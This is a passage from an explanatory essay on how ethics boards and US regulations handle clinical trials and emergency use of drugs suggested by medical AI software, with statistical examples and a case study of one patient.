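The trial's design also has to allow researchers to discover that the software is wrong. If only patients with a favourable prediction get the drug, nobody will learn how the others would have responded. The solution is to assign the drug at random within each predicted group, but a good test of the predictions takes many patients. If *N* patients are split evenly between the two groups, and half of each group gets the drug, then:

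variance of the drug's average effect = 4σ²/*N*

variance of the difference in effect between the groups = 16σ²/*N*

Here σ² is the variance of the outcome. The trial therefore needs four times as many patients to detect a 10-point difference in benefit between the groups as to detect an average benefit of 10 points.

On consent, CenterWatch's *Key Ways AI is Impacting IRB Review* advises boards to make sure the consent form covers AI if the AI makes treatment decisions during the study. Patients in this trial should learn that both the drug and the software are unproven, and who can overrule the software. Eto and colleagues add that patients and professionals must be able to contest the AI's output without penalty.

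Stopping rules should exist before the first patient enrols, because people find it harder to admit failure once a trial is under way. To set them, the board has to decide whether it is worse to continue with a dangerous drug or to stop a tolerable one. Suppose a serious reaction rate of 10% is tolerable, and the trial stops if at least three of the first ten patients have such a reaction. This rule would stop the trial 7% of the time if the drug's true rate were 10%, but only 62% of the time if it were 30%. Stopping at two reactions would raise those figures to 26% and 85%.

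Researchers who believe in a treatment shouldn't be the only people applying these rules. An independent data monitoring committee, like the safety board in the Kenyan trial, should also review the results during the trial. It should compare the drug's effect in the two predicted groups. The physicians in the online experiments had the data for this comparison but did not make it well.

The software may also change during the study. Eto and colleagues say that someone must assess any material change to its behaviour, training data or function and decide whether the board needs to review it again. A change also weakens the evidence. If a trial finds no serious errors in 300 patients but the developer replaces the model after the first 150, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2% on the new model's rate of serious errors, not 1%. The simplest solution is to freeze the software until the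 trial ends, but dangerous faults must be an exception. Federal rules allow researchers to remove an immediate hazard before the board approves the change.

Two reporting standards help boards check these points. SPIRIT-AI covers trial protocols, in which researchers should specify the software version, how they will handle poor or missing input data, how the output will contribute to decisions, and how they will analyse errors. DECIDE-AI covers reports of small, early studies in live use. These reports should describe how clinicians used the software, what errors occurred, and when and why anyone modified the system. Both are disclosure standards, so a protocol can satisfy SPIRIT-AI and still describe an unsafe trial.

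Finally, the board needs a plan for switching the software off. If the trial stops early, some patients will be partway through treatment the software helped choose, and a named clinician has to take over their care.

### Legal routes for an individual patient

Some patients can't wait for a trial, and the FDA's expanded access system lets physicians treat them with drugs it has not approved. Rules from 1987 allowed emergency access but gave no criteria for treating individuals. According to the FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2009), critics complained of inconsistent policies and preferential access for some groups of patients, and Congress responded with specific provisions in 1997.

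The table gives the main US routes. The last two concern consent and do not replace the FDA's permission to use an unapproved drug.

| Route | What the physician must do | Ethics board's role |
|---|---|---|
| Single-patient expanded access | Determine that the drug's probable risk is no greater than the disease's | Reviews the treatment beforehand, or its chair agrees to it |
| Emergency expanded access | Explain to the FDA, by telephone if necessary, how the case meets the same criteria, and send a written submission within 15 working days | Receives a report within five working days of the treatment |
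| Emergency use without consent (21 CFR 50.23) | Certify four facts in writing, together with a physician not involved in the study | Receives the certification within five working days |
| Emergency research without prior consent (21 CFR 50.24) | Follow the approved protocol and document attempts to reach the patient's representative | Approves the whole study beforehand |

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, revised in 2024, is an ethical code, not a law. It allows a physician to give an individual an unproven treatment when approved options are inadequate and the patient can't join a trial. The physician must first seek expert advice, weigh the risks, burdens and benefits, and obtain informed consent. Under the Declaration, researchers should then study the treatment, and nobody may use this exception to avoid the protections for research participants. The standard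 is useful for repurposed drugs because US law leaves so much about their use to the physician's judgement.

### One patient with days to decide

A 44-year-old woman has a rare inflammatory disease that is damaging her liver. Approved drugs have failed, and her physician expects the damage to become irreversible in about ten days. Software that searches medical research for links between drugs and diseases proposes a drug that a company is testing for another condition but that nobody has tried for hers.

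Her physician should first confirm that the studies behind the suggestion exist, read them, and look for reasons the drug might harm her, such as liver toxicity. A specialist in the disease should also give an opinion before seeing what the software proposed.

The physician then has to establish that no clinical trial is available to the patient, as FDA's *Expanded Access* explains. In every case, the company must also agree to supply the drug, according to Columbia University's *Expanded Access of Investigational Products*. The University of Nevada, Reno's *FDA Regulations for Treatment or Emergency Uses of Investigational Drugs* says that if the company agrees but will not let the physician work under its existing FDA application, the physician has to file a new one.

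Two sections of the federal rules set the main conditions. The first, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires the FDA to find that her disease is serious or immediately life-threatening, that she has no satisfactory alternative, and that the potential benefit justifies the potential risks. The second, reproduced by FindLaw, requires her physician to determine that the drug probably poses no greater risk than the disease.

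The physician's determination is a weak safeguard. If a disease is likely to kill, almost any drug will meet the requirement, and nobody can reliably estimate the risk of a drug that few people have taken. The FDA's assessment of potential benefit is therefore the more important check. The software's confidence should not count as evidence of benefit unless someone has measured how often its past suggestions worked.

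Treatment normally begins 30 days after the FDA receives the application, but the agency can allow it sooner. The woman needs a quick answer, and her physician can use the emergency route if she deteriorates before the paperwork is ready. FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2016), updated in 2017, explains that the physician can ask the agency to waive the requirement for a full ethics board meeting if the board's chair agrees to the treatment.

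The woman should hear that the drug is untested for her disease, that software suggested it, and what is known about the software's record. She and her physician should agree on when to stop treatment, for example if a liver test passes a set level or she has not improved after two weeks. The rules generally allow one course of treatment for a fixed period, and the physician or company must send the FDA a written summary of the results afterwards, including any adverse effects.

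### The same patient with minutes to decide

Now suppose that the woman arrives unconscious, with her blood pressure collapsing, and nobody can reach her husband. The software proposes the same drug. To use it without consent, her physician and an uninvolved physician would have to certify that:

- her life is in danger and she needs the drug;
- she cannot communicate or give valid consent;
- there is no time to get consent from her legal representative;
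- no approved or generally recognised treatment is at least as likely to save her.

If there is no time to find a second physician, the patient's own physician may go ahead and obtain a second physician's written review within five working days. But nobody could honestly certify the last fact based on an untested suggestion, because standard emergency care has a record of saving people in shock.

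The practical obstacles are just as serious. Her physician still needs the company's agreement and the FDA's authorisation. The FDA takes emergency calls day and night, but she doesn't have time to wait for a call, and the drug is probably not in the hospital. Her physician should continue standard emergency care.

The situation would be different if the hospital were already running an emergency trial of the drug. Section 50.24 allows researchers to enrol people in such a trial without prior consent if their lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, the research could directly benefit them, and requiring consent would make the trial impracticable. The researchers must consult the community and publicise the trial before it starts, and appoint an independent data monitoring committee. They must also try to reach a patient's representative, or give a family member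 the chance to object, within the time in which treatment could work. Her physician would then be following a plan that other people had examined without time pressure. This exception does not cover a treatment that software suggests at the bedside, unless the approved plan included the software and its possible recommendations.

If the software instead proposed an untested use of an approved drug that the hospital already stocks, the law would leave the choice largely to her physician. The physician's judgement would then be the only real safeguard, and there would be little time to exercise it. A doctor who cannot check the software's reasoning or the drug's contraindications should not give an untested treatment merely because the software suggested it.

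### What her recovery would prove

If the woman in the version with ten days takes the drug and recovers, her recovery would be weak evidence that the drug worked or that the software made a good choice. She may have had a natural remission or a delayed response to an earlier drug, or her doctors may have misdiagnosed her disease.

Suppose that one in 100 of the software's suggestions is a drug that works, that 40% of patients recover on such a drug, and that 2% recover on a useless one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that her drug works is now:

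(0.01 × 0.40) / (0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 17%

One recovery has raised the probability that the drug works from 1% to 17%, which is enough to justify a trial but not to make the drug standard treatment. If the disease resembled Lyndsay syndrome, where 70% of patients recovered without help, one recovery would be almost no evidence.

Publicity makes the problem worse because journals and newspapers are more likely to report recoveries than failures. If 200 patients around the world tried useless drugs because software suggested them, and each had a 2% chance of recovering anyway, about four would recover, and the chance of at least one recovery would be 98%. Readers who heard only about the recoveries would think the software was remarkably good at choosing treatments. A register that recorded every attempt before treatment began would reveal the failures too.

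### Expertise, timing and the case against more review

Critics doubt that ethics boards are equipped for this work. Eto and colleagues write that boards often struggle to keep pace with AI, which developers revise repeatedly and which can affect many people outside a study. The HHS advisory committee also criticised the rules, saying most boards would read them as barring consideration of harm to whole groups from later use of the results, although boards may count the expected benefits to society. A board could therefore follow the rules and approve a study without considering whether the software would later disadvantage a particular group of patients.

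Ethics boards typically review studies under FDA rules every year, so another complaint, that a board sees a system only once, is partly unfair. However, software can change several times between reviews, and the board's authority ends when the study does. If the hospital then puts the software into routine use, somebody else has to watch for errors.

Eto and colleagues propose reviewing a system in three stages: when it learns from old data, when people evaluate its output without acting on it, and when it influences real decisions. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls this approach an "emerging gold standard" and says that each later stage needs a new application or an amendment to the original one. For the last stage, Eto and colleagues want researchers to specify what they will monitor, how often, who is responsible, and which results would lead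 them to change or stop the study.

Other remedies are meant to keep boards better informed. The MRCT Center advises them to consult outside experts on unfamiliar questions. The University of Washington requires researchers to submit a supplementary form about AI, and has widened its definition of a human subject so that its board reviews some research on records without names. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) proposes special training and review templates for ethics committees. It also suggests temporary, closely supervised use in real clinics, an approach similar to Utah's, and warns that the new tools must not create bureaucratic bottlenecks.

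That warning leads to the best argument against more review, which is that delay can also harm patients. If software would prevent one death per 1,000 patients in a hospital that treats 20,000 a year, a three-month delay would lead to five more deaths. Extra review would be justified only if it prevented greater harm from other systems, and reviewers can't know beforehand which systems are good.

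More review could also discourage hospitals from doing research. As the burden grows, they have more reason to call their projects service improvement and collect less evidence. The Oxford proposal would reduce this problem by requiring approval for any innovative or experimental use, but boards would then have many more applications to review.

There is also little evidence that the proposed remedies make patients safer. Eto and colleagues criticise supplementary questions from the Department of Veterans Affairs because the pilot measured reviewers' attitudes, not whether the questions improved protection. The same objection applies to their own framework. They report that at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted it and that reviewers feel more confident, but confident reviewers can still miss a dangerous flaw.

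Researchers could test boards much as they test the software. They could write protocols with planted faults, such as a missing stopping rule or a model that updates itself halfway through, and randomly assign boards to review them with or without the extra tools. Counting the faults each board found and the days it took would show whether the tools were worth the delay.
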